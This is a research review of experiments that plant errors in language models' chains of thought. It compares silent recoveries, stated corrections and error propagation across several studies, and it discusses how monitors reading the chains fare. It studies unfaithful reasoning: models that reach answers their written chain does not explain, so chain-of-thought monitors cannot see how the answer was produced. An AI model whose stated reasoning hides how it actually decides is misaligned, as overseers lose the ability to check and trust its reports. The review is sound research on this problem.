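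If a study includes only questions that the model first answered correctly, the answer-change rate and the recovery rate add up to 100%, because every changed answer is wrong and every unchanged answer is right. If it includes all questions, the sum is only close to 100%. Suppose a model first answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. After the experimenter plants the errors, 50 of those 80 answers stay right and 30 become wrong. Of the 20 answers that were already wrong, 12 stay the same, 5 change to a different wrong answer and 3 become right. The answer-change rate is (30 + 5 + 3)/100 = 38%, and the recovery rate is (50 + 3)/100 = 53%. They add up to 91% because the 12 unchanged wrong answers count towards neither rate and the 3 that became right count towards both.

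Researchers can interpret the same result in opposite ways. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) compared several ways of prompting a model and treated frequent answer changes as a sign of more faithful reasoning. In a study of self-correction, many of those changes would count as failures to recover. A high recovery rate is also ambiguous, because it includes both stated corrections and silent recoveries.

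## Silent recovery, stated correction and error propagation

An experimenter might insert the error "4 × 3 = 14" into a model's chain of thought and find that the model still gives the correct answer, 17. Researchers testing self-correction would count this as a success, while those testing whether the answer depends on the chain, as Lanham and colleagues did, would count it as evidence that it does not.

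Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, scored such results as successes. They altered correct chains from nine open-weight reasoning models and had each model continue eight times from there. They called a model robust on a problem if at least five of the eight answers were right, and by that standard the models withstood most of the changes. Expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", seemed to help. Rewording a chain without changing its meaning removed many of these expressions and made the answers less accurate.

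Part of the disagreement disappears if researchers separate stated corrections, which explain why the answer did not change, from silent recoveries, which give no explanation.

Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) built this distinction into their faithfulness score in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*. They inserted a misleading step into a chain, such as one that restated the answer options with every letter moved along by one. They counted the result as faithful only if the model explicitly corrected the step and kept its conclusion, or did not explicitly correct it and changed its conclusion as the step implied, in this example to the next letter. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, six open-weight models met this standard 46% to 58% of the time.

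In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) planted a whole passage of flawed reasoning that argued for one wrong answer. For the model's output to count as faithful, each part had to support the same answer as the part before it or explain why it didn't. The planted passage also had to change the conclusion of the model's later reasoning or its final answer.

| Outcome | Self-correction test | Answer-change test | Xiong and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
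|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error propagation | Failure | Answer depends on the chain | Faithful | Faithful |
| Stated correction | Success | No sign of dependence | Faithful | Unfaithful |
| Silent recovery | Success | No sign of dependence | Unfaithful | Unfaithful |

The two faithfulness scores still differ on stated corrections. Under Han and colleagues' formula, a model that explicitly corrects the error and returns to its original answer is consistent but fails the second condition, because its conclusion has not changed. That seems too strict, since the planted passage did change what the model wrote.

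Han and colleagues found that their twelve open-weight models averaged 24% on code and 28% on maths, compared with 70% on legal questions. They attribute the low scores to silent corrections, which they think are more likely when a problem has only one right answer. Most failures were inconsistencies, but some of the gap may come from stated corrections that the formula rejects.

Silent recovery is ambiguous under all of these scores. The model may never have used the planted line, or it may have detected the error and corrected it without writing the correction down, and the text looks the same either way. A stated correction isn't conclusive either, because it can have no effect on the model's answer.

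### Hand-labelled recoveries in word problems

In 2024, Yee and colleagues sorted recoveries made by GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B by hand. For each model, they sampled 300 correctly answered problems from each of four sets of arithmetic word problems (MultiArith, ASDiv, SVAMP and GSM8K). Three trained students labelled the responses and met weekly to compare their decisions. The models are now old, so their recovery rates are mainly of historical interest.

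They called a recovery faithful if the text showed a repair. The repair could be a stated correction, but it could also be a redone calculation or the correct value written straight after the error, with no comment that anything was wrong. They called a recovery unfaithful if the right value reappeared with no visible source, or after text that made no sense.

All three models recovered more often when a number was too high by 101 instead of 1, but they did so in different ways. These are the results for GSM8K, as shares of all responses:

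| Model | Visible repair, error of 1 | Visible repair, error of 101 | No visible repair, error of 1 | No visible repair, error of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 51% | 81% | 28% | 17% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3% | 2% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3% | 7% | 29% | 72% |

Reporting only the final answers would have shown the same trend in all three models and hidden the fact that GPT-4 usually wrote out its corrections, while Claude almost never did.

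In another experiment, Yee and colleagues replaced ten random characters in the text before the error but left the numbers unchanged. They expected the garbled text to make the models more likely to detect mistakes. On GSM8K, GPT-4's recoveries with a visible repair rose from 52% to 69%, and those without one fell from 27% to 14%. Claude's recoveries with a visible repair fell from 3% to 1%, and those without one rose from 66% to 97%. Claude may have detected more mistakes, or the damaged text may have led it to disregard the passage and work from the question again.

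Telling the models to be "careful to notice and fix any mistakes" raised Claude's visible repairs on GSM8K from 3% to 16% and lowered its other recoveries from 66% to 61%. An instruction can therefore change how often a model shows its repairs more than it changes how often the model recovers.

In the experiment on error position, GPT-4's visible repairs followed the same order as its total recoveries, from miscopied numbers down to repeated wrong results. Its other recoveries followed that order on GSM8K but not on SVAMP:

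| Planted error | Visible repair, GSM8K | No visible repair, GSM8K | Visible repair, SVAMP | No visible repair, SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscopied number | 58% | 37% | 68% | 30% |
| Wrong result, once | 52% | 27% | 55% | 21% |
| Wrong result, repeated | 13% | 14% | 14% | 41% |

### One mechanism or two

Yee and colleagues borrow their reasoning from psychology. If an injury impairs one ability and leaves another intact, psychologists take this as evidence that the two rely on different processes. Similarly, if a change to the chain makes visible repairs more common and silent ones less common, a single process is less likely to produce both. Yee and colleagues conclude that the models have two modes of reasoning, and that the text shows how the model reached its conclusion in only one of them.

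The opposite effects are weaker evidence than they look, because each response can count as only one kind of recovery. GPT-4 recovered from 98% of the large errors on GSM8K and stated the correction in 81% of cases, so silent recoveries could not exceed 19%. A single process that detects errors, followed by a separate decision about whether to mention them, could produce this pattern.

The SVAMP results are harder to explain this way. When the wrong result appeared twice instead of once, GPT-4's total recovery rate fell from 77% to 54%, but its silent recoveries nearly doubled. On GSM8K, the same change reduced both kinds of recovery.

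Larger errors increased both kinds of recovery in Llama, so the two don't move in opposite directions in every model. The pattern also depends somewhat on the labels. When Yee and colleagues left out recoveries that followed incoherent text, the effects of garbled characters on GPT-4's two kinds of recovery no longer differed significantly.

### Planted errors on easy and hard tasks

Jia and Mu applied a similar three-way division to far more text, using a judge model instead of the students. Their verbal errors included asserting a wrong answer, ruling out the right one, reversing a conclusion, drawing a misleading analogy and contradicting a factual premise.

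They collected 21,238 continuations from Google's Gemma 2 9B and repeated the test on two other models. The accuracy column shows how often each model was right before they planted any errors.

| Model | Task | Accuracy | Silent recovery | Stated correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
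| Gemma 2 9B | BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 55.3% | 79.7% | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 40.8% | 7.5% | 29.8% | 62.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BIG-Bench Hard | 40.1% | 17.7% | 16.7% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | GSM8K | 38.5% | 83.9% | 10.9% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | MMLU | 52.4% | 51.3% | 46.0% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | BIG-Bench Hard | 20.2% | 41.0% | 42.3% | 16.8% |

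On GSM8K, Gemma recovered from 96% of planted errors but almost never mentioned them. In a typical case, a planted step gives a girl 12 apples, and the model continues with the correct number, 8, without noting the change. The recovery rate therefore doesn't measure how often the model states a correction.

For Gemma and Llama, errors propagate least on GSM8K and most on BIG-Bench Hard. Jia and Mu conclude that a chain goes from "decorative to load-bearing" as the task gets harder for the model. The model can solve an easy problem without the altered step, but it has little else to rely on when the problem is hard.

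### Separating difficulty from the kind of error

Jia and Mu at first planted only numerical errors in GSM8K and only verbal ones in the other two benchmarks, so comparing the benchmarks can't separate the effect of task difficulty from that of error type. Numerical errors might be easier to ignore. They therefore tested the missing combinations, using multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard as the hard task. Propagation was higher there than on GSM8K for both kinds of error, by about 61 percentage points for numerical errors and 12 for verbal ones.

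Difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the variation explained by the statistical model when the kind of error is entered first, and 96.7% when difficulty is entered first. The model represents difficulty as a ranking of four groups of tasks, from GSM8K up to multistep arithmetic, so any difference between the groups counts as a difference in difficulty, including their subjects and answer formats.

Comparing subjects within MMLU is cleaner because they share a format and a set of planted errors. The propagation rate was 7.5% in high-school psychology, where Gemma answered 93% of questions correctly, and 52.2% in college mathematics, where it answered 36% correctly.

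Lucky guesses may explain part of even this contrast. If Gemma either knew the answer to an MMLU question or picked at random from the four options, about 60% of its correct answers in college mathematics were guesses. Almost any change to the chain could have turned such a guess into a wrong answer.

Jia and Mu checked whether the continuations reused words or numbers that appeared only in the planted version of the step. On MMLU, 3.8% of these reappeared in continuations that ended in a wrong answer, compared with 1.9% in silent recoveries. The direction of the difference supports their reading, but the overlap is small in both groups.

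In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence for the effect of difficulty. They studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, without planting errors, and tried to predict each model's final answer from the early part of its chain. They trained probes on the activations, made the model answer early, and used a monitor to check whether the text so far had revealed an answer.

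On MMLU, the probes and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, well before the monitor could predict the answer. On the harder GPQA Diamond questions, all three methods started near chance and improved as the chain went on. This contrast was sharp for DeepSeek-R1 and weaker for gpt-oss-120b. Smaller DeepSeek models also reached their MMLU answers later than the full-sized one, which suggests that difficulty relative to the model matters more than the task itself.

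Jia and Mu see a dilemma here for anyone who monitors chains. On easy tasks the chain has little bearing on the answer, and on hard tasks the model may follow an error to the end before a monitor can step in. On hard tasks, though, the chain does affect the answer, and a monitor that reads all of it before anyone acts on the answer could still catch the error.

Whether a model recovers may depend on where the error occurs as well as on the problem's difficulty. Early errors did more harm than late ones in Jia and Mu's tests, but *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) reports the reverse for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K. A wrong number in the second step of four reduced accuracy by about 15%, and one in the last step reduced it by about 52%. The last step usually contains the answer, so an error there may change the answer itself. Jia and Mu planted errors no later than three-quarters of the way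 through, which may explain the different results.

### The contrast with reasoning models

DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, a small model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, propagated fewer errors than Llama on every task and fewer than Gemma on every task except GSM8K, although it was less accurate than Gemma on all of them. Jia and Mu suggest that reasoning training made the model more likely to check its work.

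This model propagated fewer errors on MMLU than on GSM8K, which they describe as breaking the link between accuracy and propagation. But it was also more accurate on MMLU, and ranking the three tasks by its own accuracy gives the order that the difficulty account predicts.

The comparison between models is less reliable. Jia and Mu planted errors only in the steps that DeepSeek-R1-Distill wrote after its thinking section. If the thinking remained in its input, the model could recover by copying the correct result from there, which Gemma and Llama could not do. Jia and Mu also kept only responses with at least four such steps, which left 1,603 continuations.

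Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic errors inside the thinking section. On GSM8K, three larger R1-Distill models reached a wrong result in their thinking but still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. Their thinking returned to the right result in fewer than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B's thinking recovered more often, in 43% of cases on GSM8K and 82% on a set of harder maths problems.

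Phan and colleagues describe the recoveries within the thinking as explicit, but they identified them by whether the thinking ended in the right result. Some of these recoveries could therefore be silent, so the true rate of stated correction may be even lower. Training a model to reason at length evidently doesn't guarantee that it will write down its corrections.

### How the judge's wording changes the labels

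Yee and colleagues labelled responses by hand because they could not get a language model to do it accurately. Jia and Mu also had trouble labelling responses automatically. They first used a keyword rule that looked for words such as "wait" and "actually", but some of the planted errors contained those words, so they switched to a judge model, Claude Haiku.

Suppose the model continues from "4 × 3 = 14" with "The notebook costs 5. 12 + 5 = 17." By Jia and Mu's definition this is a silent recovery, because nothing shows that the model noticed the error. But their instructions to the judge also included an "implicit correction" clause, under which a calculation with the correct value counts as self-correction, so the judge could give this chain either label.

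To test how much this mattered, the judge relabelled all 15,336 recoveries under four sets of instructions. The silent share was 4.0% with the narrowest definition of silent recovery and 89.2% when a correction had to be explicit. The relabelling could not change the propagation rate, because it covered only recoveries and a continuation counts as propagation if its final answer is wrong.

The labels also seem to vary between parts of the study. When the planted error on GSM8K doubled a number and added three, the judge found stated corrections in 0.4% of Gemma's continuations. In a separate run that only doubled the number, it found them in 21.8%. Such a small change in the error is unlikely to have affected the model's behaviour that much.

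Two people then labelled 500 of Gemma's continuations without seeing the judge's decisions. They agreed with each other on 97.4% (Cohen's kappa 0.93) and never disagreed about which ones were propagation. People can evidently apply the three labels consistently if they have clear definitions and worked examples.

The labels the two annotators agreed on matched the study's for 96.2% of continuations when the only distinction was between propagation and recovery, but for only 76.0% when recovery was divided into silent recovery and stated correction. Agreement on these three outcomes was 98.6% for GSM8K, 71.7% for MMLU and 61.6% for BIG-Bench Hard. In most of the disagreements, the study's label was stated correction but both annotators read the continuation as a silent recovery. The sample deliberately included many disputed cases, but agreement was similar, at 76.7%, in a small random subset.

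The finding that Gemma usually recovers silently on GSM8K is therefore well supported. Its rates of stated correction on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard are probably much too high. Labels agreed best with human judgments when the instructions required an explicit correction, at 84%, compared with 63% for the instructions behind the published figures. DeepSeek-R1-Distill's higher rate of stated correction is also uncertain because nobody checked its labels by hand.

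The two annotators also found that, of 35 BIG-Bench Hard continuations the program had marked as wrong, 14 had the right answer. In most of these, the program had mistaken a stray letter "A" for the model's choice. If the program mismarked answers at the same rate throughout the benchmark, propagation on BIG-Bench Hard would fall from 40.9% to about 25%, barely above the 22.3% on MMLU.

This weakens the comparison between those two benchmarks, as Jia and Mu acknowledge. It doesn't affect the comparison between subjects within MMLU, where the annotators confirmed every wrong answer they checked. The annotators' sample didn't include hard arithmetic, but that result is probably unaffected too, because the answers are whole numbers that a program can match easily.

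### Predicting the outcome from activations

Jia and Mu also trained probes to predict the outcome from Gemma's activations just before, at and just after the planted error. A probe for silent recovery reached an AUROC of 0.85, and one for error propagation reached 0.78. Activations early in the continuation therefore contain at least some information about what the model will do.

The labelling problem also affected the probes. On the same activations, a probe for all three outcomes was 99.9% accurate with the keyword rule's labels but 75.0% accurate with the judge's. The rule's labels were tied to the kind of planted error, so the probe had scored well by recognising that instead of the model's response. On about 200 continuations labelled by a person, the silent-recovery probe was 66.7% accurate, compared with 60.6% for always answering "silent".

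To test whether these patterns control the outcome, Jia and Mu added the direction a probe had learned to Gemma's activations during generation. Adding one direction had no more effect than adding a random one. Adding eight at once, at the strongest setting, turned 14 of 57 cases of error propagation into recoveries. The probes may therefore be detecting a side effect of the process that determines the outcome.

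In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes detected planted errors in five models with an AUROC above 0.98 but did not predict whether the errors would reach the final answer.

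## How often models correct errors planted in their reasoning

Published recovery rates for planted errors range from about 1% to almost 100%, sometimes for the same model. Much of this variation comes from where the experimenter places the error and how much wrong text accompanies it.

### The same error in two places

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the necessary knowledge or because it does not use knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these cases by placing the same error in either the user's message or the model's own reply. In one condition, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the model's reply begins with "The answer is 3", which the model can then continue. A model that corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply evidently has the necessary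 knowledge.

Tsui calls the gap between the two conditions the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Accuracy here is the share of items on which the model ends with the correct answer. If a model gets 80% right when the error is in the user's message and 28% right when it is in the model's own turn, the blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 0.65, a relative drop in accuracy of 65%. A score of 0 means the position of the error makes no difference, and a negative score means the model does better when the error is in its own turn.

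Tsui tested 14 open-weight models without reasoning: four Llama models, seven Qwen models, DeepSeek-V3, Phi-4 and Mistral Small. Four of the Qwen models can reason, but Tsui ran them with thinking turned off. The blind spot averaged 64.5%. The table gives the average accuracy of the 14 models on the three datasets, and its last column shows the results when Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

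| Dataset | Planted error | Items | In user's message | In model's turn | In model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | A wrong answer to a trivial question | 286 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | A mistake that GPT-4.1 wrote into a worked solution | 1,313 | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | A real error from a model's solution to a maths problem | 448 | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

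Models varied widely around the averages. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 98% of the errors in its own turn and Qwen3-14B corrected 0.4%. Model size explains little of this variation. Qwen2.5 did better on GSM8K-SC at 72 billion parameters than at 7 billion (58% against 19%), but Qwen3 did slightly worse at 235 billion than at 14 billion (7% against 9%).

Because the blind spot is a ratio, it can also be high for a model that rarely succeeds in either condition. Llama 3.1 8B has a blind spot of 89% on PRM800K-SC, where it got 2% right when the error was in its own turn and only 18% right when the error was in the user's message. Lack of knowledge therefore explains most of its failures there.

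The two conditions also differ because a user's message calls for a reply, while a model whose turn already contains a finished answer can stop, as it does in Tsui's example. Some of the blind spot may therefore come from models treating the reply as complete. Tsui accepts that the design cannot separate the effect of whose text it is from the effect of its position in the conversation.

The gap also appears outside arithmetic. Four of the models had an average blind spot of 62.8% on logical deduction and on tracking objects that people swap. The two closed models Tsui tested also had blind spots, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4's blind spot was largest on the easiest questions, where it corrected 99.7% of the errors in the user's message but 42.7% of those in its own turn.

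### What "Wait" changes

Adding "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% and raised average accuracy across the three datasets from 29% to 75%, without any training. Tsui concludes that these models already had the ability to correct the errors but that something kept them from using it.

The word "Wait" both keeps the model writing and suggests that something is wrong. "But" and "However" have the same two effects but helped less, with about 60% of the GSM8K-SC answers right compared with 80% for "Wait". A neutral phrase that only keeps the model writing would be a useful comparison.

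Such a hint could also lead a model to abandon a correct answer. But von Recum and colleagues found that adding "Wait" after a correct step in reasoning models' chains barely changed their success rate. Those models already use the word often, so ordinary chat models may react differently.

Tsui also looked for the blind spot in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The average difference between the activations in the two conditions gives a direction that seems to encode whether the error belongs to the model or the user. Subtracting this direction while the model processed an error in its own turn raised accuracy on GSM8K-SC from 2% to 31% for Llama and from 19% to 61% for Qwen. A random direction of the same size had almost no effect. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations along this direction, so it probably works through a different mechanism.

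### The explanation from training data

Tsui traces the blind spot to the example responses that developers train models on. People who write or rate these examples prefer polished answers, so the examples rarely include a mistake followed by a correction. Tsui counted words such as "wait", "but", "no" and "hmm" in several public collections. In five ordinary instruction datasets, the median response contained none of these words. In two large collections of text from reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. These counts exaggerate the difference in actual corrections, because long chains have more room for such words and "but" often has nothing to do with a correction.

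Tsui got better evidence by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 short reasoning traces containing corrections, which shrank the blind spot by 76.0%. More than 98% of the traces came from outside mathematics, so the model is very unlikely to have learned the answers from them. The blind spot is a ratio, so it can also shrink when accuracy on errors in the user's message falls, as it did on two of the three datasets. But most of the improvement is real, because accuracy on errors in the model's own turn rose from 14% to 62% on SCLI5, from 2% to 36% on GSM8K-SC and from 2% to 23% on PRM800K-SC.

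### A weaker result for the model's own errors

All these figures are for errors that someone else put into the model's turn. Tsui also collected errors that three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, then showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the source of the errors. For comparison, Llama 3.1 8B got 65% right when the user's message contained a planted GSM8K-SC error.

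The low rate makes sense, because a model is likely to make mistakes on problems it can't solve. Tsui treats the rate as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch, and warns that the 64.5% figure is specific to the controlled design and does not estimate how often models miss errors in ordinary use. Even the low rate may slightly overstate how often the models notice errors, since a fresh attempt at the same problem would sometimes succeed without the model noticing any error.

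*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) similarly finds that Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-4 solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when told where the error was. Inserting expressions of uncertainty did steer them away from incorrect reasoning. The paper attributes the failure mainly to poor monitoring, but the low rate suggests that these models also have trouble repairing an error once they know where it is.

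### Presenting the error as someone else's

In a follow-up, *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether the label on a message is enough to produce the gap. In one condition, they put a wrong claim into the model's earlier reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In the other conditions, they added an exact copy of the claim, labelled as a message from the user, a calculator's output or an entry in the system's memory. They counted only stated corrections and used 30 cases for each of 12 combinations of model and subject.

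| Model, arithmetic problems | Claim only in own reasoning | Best external label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 67% | 90% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 87% |
| gpt-oss-20b (reasoning) | 77% | 93% |
| Qwen3-30B (reasoning) | 53% | 83% |

The best label significantly raised the rate of stated correction in 10 of the 12 combinations, by 23 to 93 percentage points. The gain for gpt-oss-20b was too small to rule out chance in a sample of 30.

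Chen and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the label, but the labeled copy also repeats the claim and singles it out for checking. In a test on Qwen2.5-72B, they set the copy apart with brackets or tags that named no speaker. That alone produced part of the increase in corrections, and naming a speaker added more. The labels led the models to write out corrections but did not improve their final answers, since the models had often already worked out the right answer without stating it.

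### Reasoning models and unhelpful thoughts

Tsui found that reasoning models have little or no blind spot. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-70B solved 92% of the GSM8K-SC problems with the error in its own turn and 89% with the error in the user's message. Qwen3-32B averaged 4.5% over the three datasets with thinking turned off and 89% with it on. Ordinary models came close to the reasoning models when Tsui added "Wait". DeepSeek-V3 rose from 57% to 90%, compared with 91% for R1, the reasoning model built on it.

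This advantage doesn't extend to every kind of bad text. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* tested R1-Distill models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, with some further tests on two other open families, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep. The researchers opened the model's thinking with one of four kinds of text:

- rambling that contains no information about the problem
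- thinking about an unrelated question
- thinking about a slightly altered version of the question
- a mistaken attempt at the right question that ends in a wrong answer

The models then continued on problems from mathematics, science and programming. Without the inserted text, every R1-Distill model averaged above 70%. All four kinds of inserted text lowered accuracy, the rambling least of all, and in the worst case the model lost 92% of its original accuracy.

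The same models could usually recognise the bad text when asked about it. Large models could almost always tell when reasoning was about an unrelated question, yet they followed that reasoning when it was planted in their own chain of thought. Mistaken attempts at the right question were harder to recognise, because the model had to check the solution or solve the problem itself.

Larger models were no better at recovering from inserted text. When the insertion was only the first tenth of a chain about an unrelated question, the smallest R1-Distill model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest, and the other two families showed a similar pattern. The researchers read 30 failures by the 70-billion-parameter model and found that it had carried on with the unrelated question in 28. In 29, it had stopped at least once to reconsider, but only to check details of the reasoning it was already following.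 Counting expressions such as "wait" would therefore have misclassified those chains as self-correcting.

Telling the models to look for mistakes changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 percentage points. Ending the inserted text with "But wait, let me think again" added 15 to 34 points when that text was a mistaken attempt or a full chain of reasoning about the altered question. Even then, the models reached at most about half of their normal accuracy on those two kinds of text. The researchers left the question of how much extra text this takes to later work.

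### Single changes inside the model's own chain

Von Recum and colleagues found much higher recovery rates in open-weight reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used only mathematics, science and logic problems that every model had solved. They cut each model's own chain of thought at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length. Six of their seven interventions altered only the last step before the cut. Three of the interventions were adversarial: a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact and the opening of a chain about an unrelated topic.

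Most models still reached the right answer nearly every time. The smallest, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, did worst. Changes near the start of the chain did more harm than later ones. A harder version of the test, run on the logic problems, inserted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between each one and the next.

| Model | Accuracy after one wrong step | Accuracy after five |
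|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.4% | 45.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.2% | 84.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.0% | 88.1% |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 96.8% | 91.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 98.4% | 93.4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 95.9% | 98.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.9% | 94.7% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.8% | 99.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.8% | 99.1% |

Recovery depended far more on the model that continued the chain than on the one that wrote it. QwQ-32B recovered on 97% of problems when it continued chains written by the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which recovered on 67% when it continued QwQ-32B's.

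A model evidently doesn't need to be good at locating errors to recover from them. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B found the first faulty step in only 18% of the logical deduction chains in a separate benchmark, but it overcame 94% of the single wrong steps in the table. It may have worked out the next step afresh without identifying the wrong one. The large models that recognised unrelated thoughts but followed them anyway detected the problem without recovering from it, so a test of error detection is a poor substitute for a test of recovery.

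### Expressed doubt

A classifier checked whether each of the 20 sentences after an intervention cast doubt on the earlier reasoning. In unaltered chains, 15% of sentences did. The share jumped after most interventions, with the largest increases after hostile or irrelevant ones, and returned to normal within about five sentences. It was only slightly higher in chains that ended in the right answer, so doubt was a weak predictor of success.

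Von Recum and colleagues nevertheless consider doubt central to recovery, mainly because of their one intervention that removed it. When another model reworded the whole chain up to the cut, the share of doubtful sentences fell to about 7% and stayed there as the original model continued. Accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other change. The rewording may have done harm in other ways too. A judge model found that 2% to 8% of the reworded chains no longer matched the original reasoning, and the change in style could itself have affected the model's behaviour.

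Inserting "Wait" to express doubt after a wrong step on the logic problems raised the success rate by less than one percentage point, partly because there was little room for improvement. Inserting it after the opening of an unrelated chain added 21 points at the earliest cut and about 7 at the latest.

### The cost in extra text

Even when a model recovers, its chain can become much longer. Von Recum and colleagues compared the length of each chain, excluding the inserted text, with that of the same model's original chain. The medians below cover all nine models.

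| Intervention | Median change | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step from another model | +6% | +14% | +8% |
| Wrong step | +16% | +32% | +16% |
| Invented fact | +20% | +66% | +18% |
| Random characters | +18% | +111% | +6% |
| Opening of an unrelated chain | +35% | +146% | +35% |
| Paragraph from Wikipedia | +158% | +665% | +167% |
| Rewording of the chain so far | −37% | −37% | −44% |

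Models therefore need fairly little extra reasoning to recover from an ordinary wrong step, and far more to recover from irrelevant text. The exception is Phi-4-reasoning-plus, whose chains grew about fivefold after a wrong step. But they also grew fivefold after a correct one, so the interruption itself probably caused most of the growth. This growth also inflates the averages that von Recum and colleagues report for each position, so medians are more informative here.

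### Five kinds of error in 13 models

A study of 13 models, five of them closed, put the faulty text in the prompt. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave each model a GSM8K question with a partial solution and asked it to finish. They compared accuracy after a clean partial solution with accuracy after one of five changes:

- a calculation with a wrong result
- a correct result converted into different units
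- a false equation attributed to the author of the problem
- missing steps, with a prompt to give the answer at once
- true but irrelevant detail

The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Wrong result | Other units | Author's false claim | Missing steps | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1 | −2 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +1 | −3 | −4 | 0 | +1 |
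| Qwen3 235B | −3 | −7 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −4 | −3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −5 | −5 | +2 | 0 | −1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −6 | −6 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | −7 | −8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Large | −8 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| GPT-4o mini | −25 | −20 | +2 | 0 | −4 |
| Ministral 8B | −29 | −6 | −2 | −10 | +3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −35 | −7 | −17 | −3 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −56 | −11 | −7 | 0 | +2 |
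| Ministral 3B | −58 | −33 | −7 | −15 | −6 |
| Average | −18 | −9 | −3 | −2 | 0 |

Wrong results did the most harm, almost all of it to small models. Among the open models, whose sizes are public, those with 8 billion parameters or fewer lost 29 to 58 points, while those with more than 100 billion lost 3 to 8. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also fit a curve to model size, but it is much less reliable than this comparison because they had to assume sizes for the closed models, including a trillion parameters for GPT-4o mini.

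The paper describes unit conversion as hard for models of every size, with losses of 20% to 30% even for the largest. Its results don't support this, because GPT-4o mini was the only large model to lose more than 8 points. Some of that loss may not reflect errors, since many questions don't specify a unit. A model could give a correct answer in seconds and fail to match an expected answer in minutes.

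The planted results were often absurd. One partial solution had 9 × 4 = 15, and another gave three quarters of 4,000 as −8,528. Strong models may do worse with more plausible errors. The study measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show how much extra text the corrections took.

### Why the rates disagree

Three of these studies tested Llama 3.1 8B on problems from GSM8K, and its results there cover almost the whole range.

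| Study | Where the error was | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and Mu | One altered step in the model's own chain | 88% |
| Tsui | A flawed solution in the user's message | 65% |
| Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal | A flawed partial solution in the prompt | 61% |
| Tsui | A flawed solution in the model's turn | 2% |

The two tests that put the error in the prompt give similar results, but the two that put it in the model's own turn differ by 86 points, partly because of their designs. Jia and Mu's rate covers only problems the model had already solved, and their chains stopped at the altered step, so no later steps depended on it. Tsui included problems the model might never have solved, used solutions it had not written, and kept only mistakes that lead to a wrong answer if followed. GPT-4.1 had carried each mistake through to a wrong answer, so the later steps probably already built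 on it. Some of the mistakes in Tsui's test were also misreadings or bad plans, which a model cannot correct by copying a number from the question.

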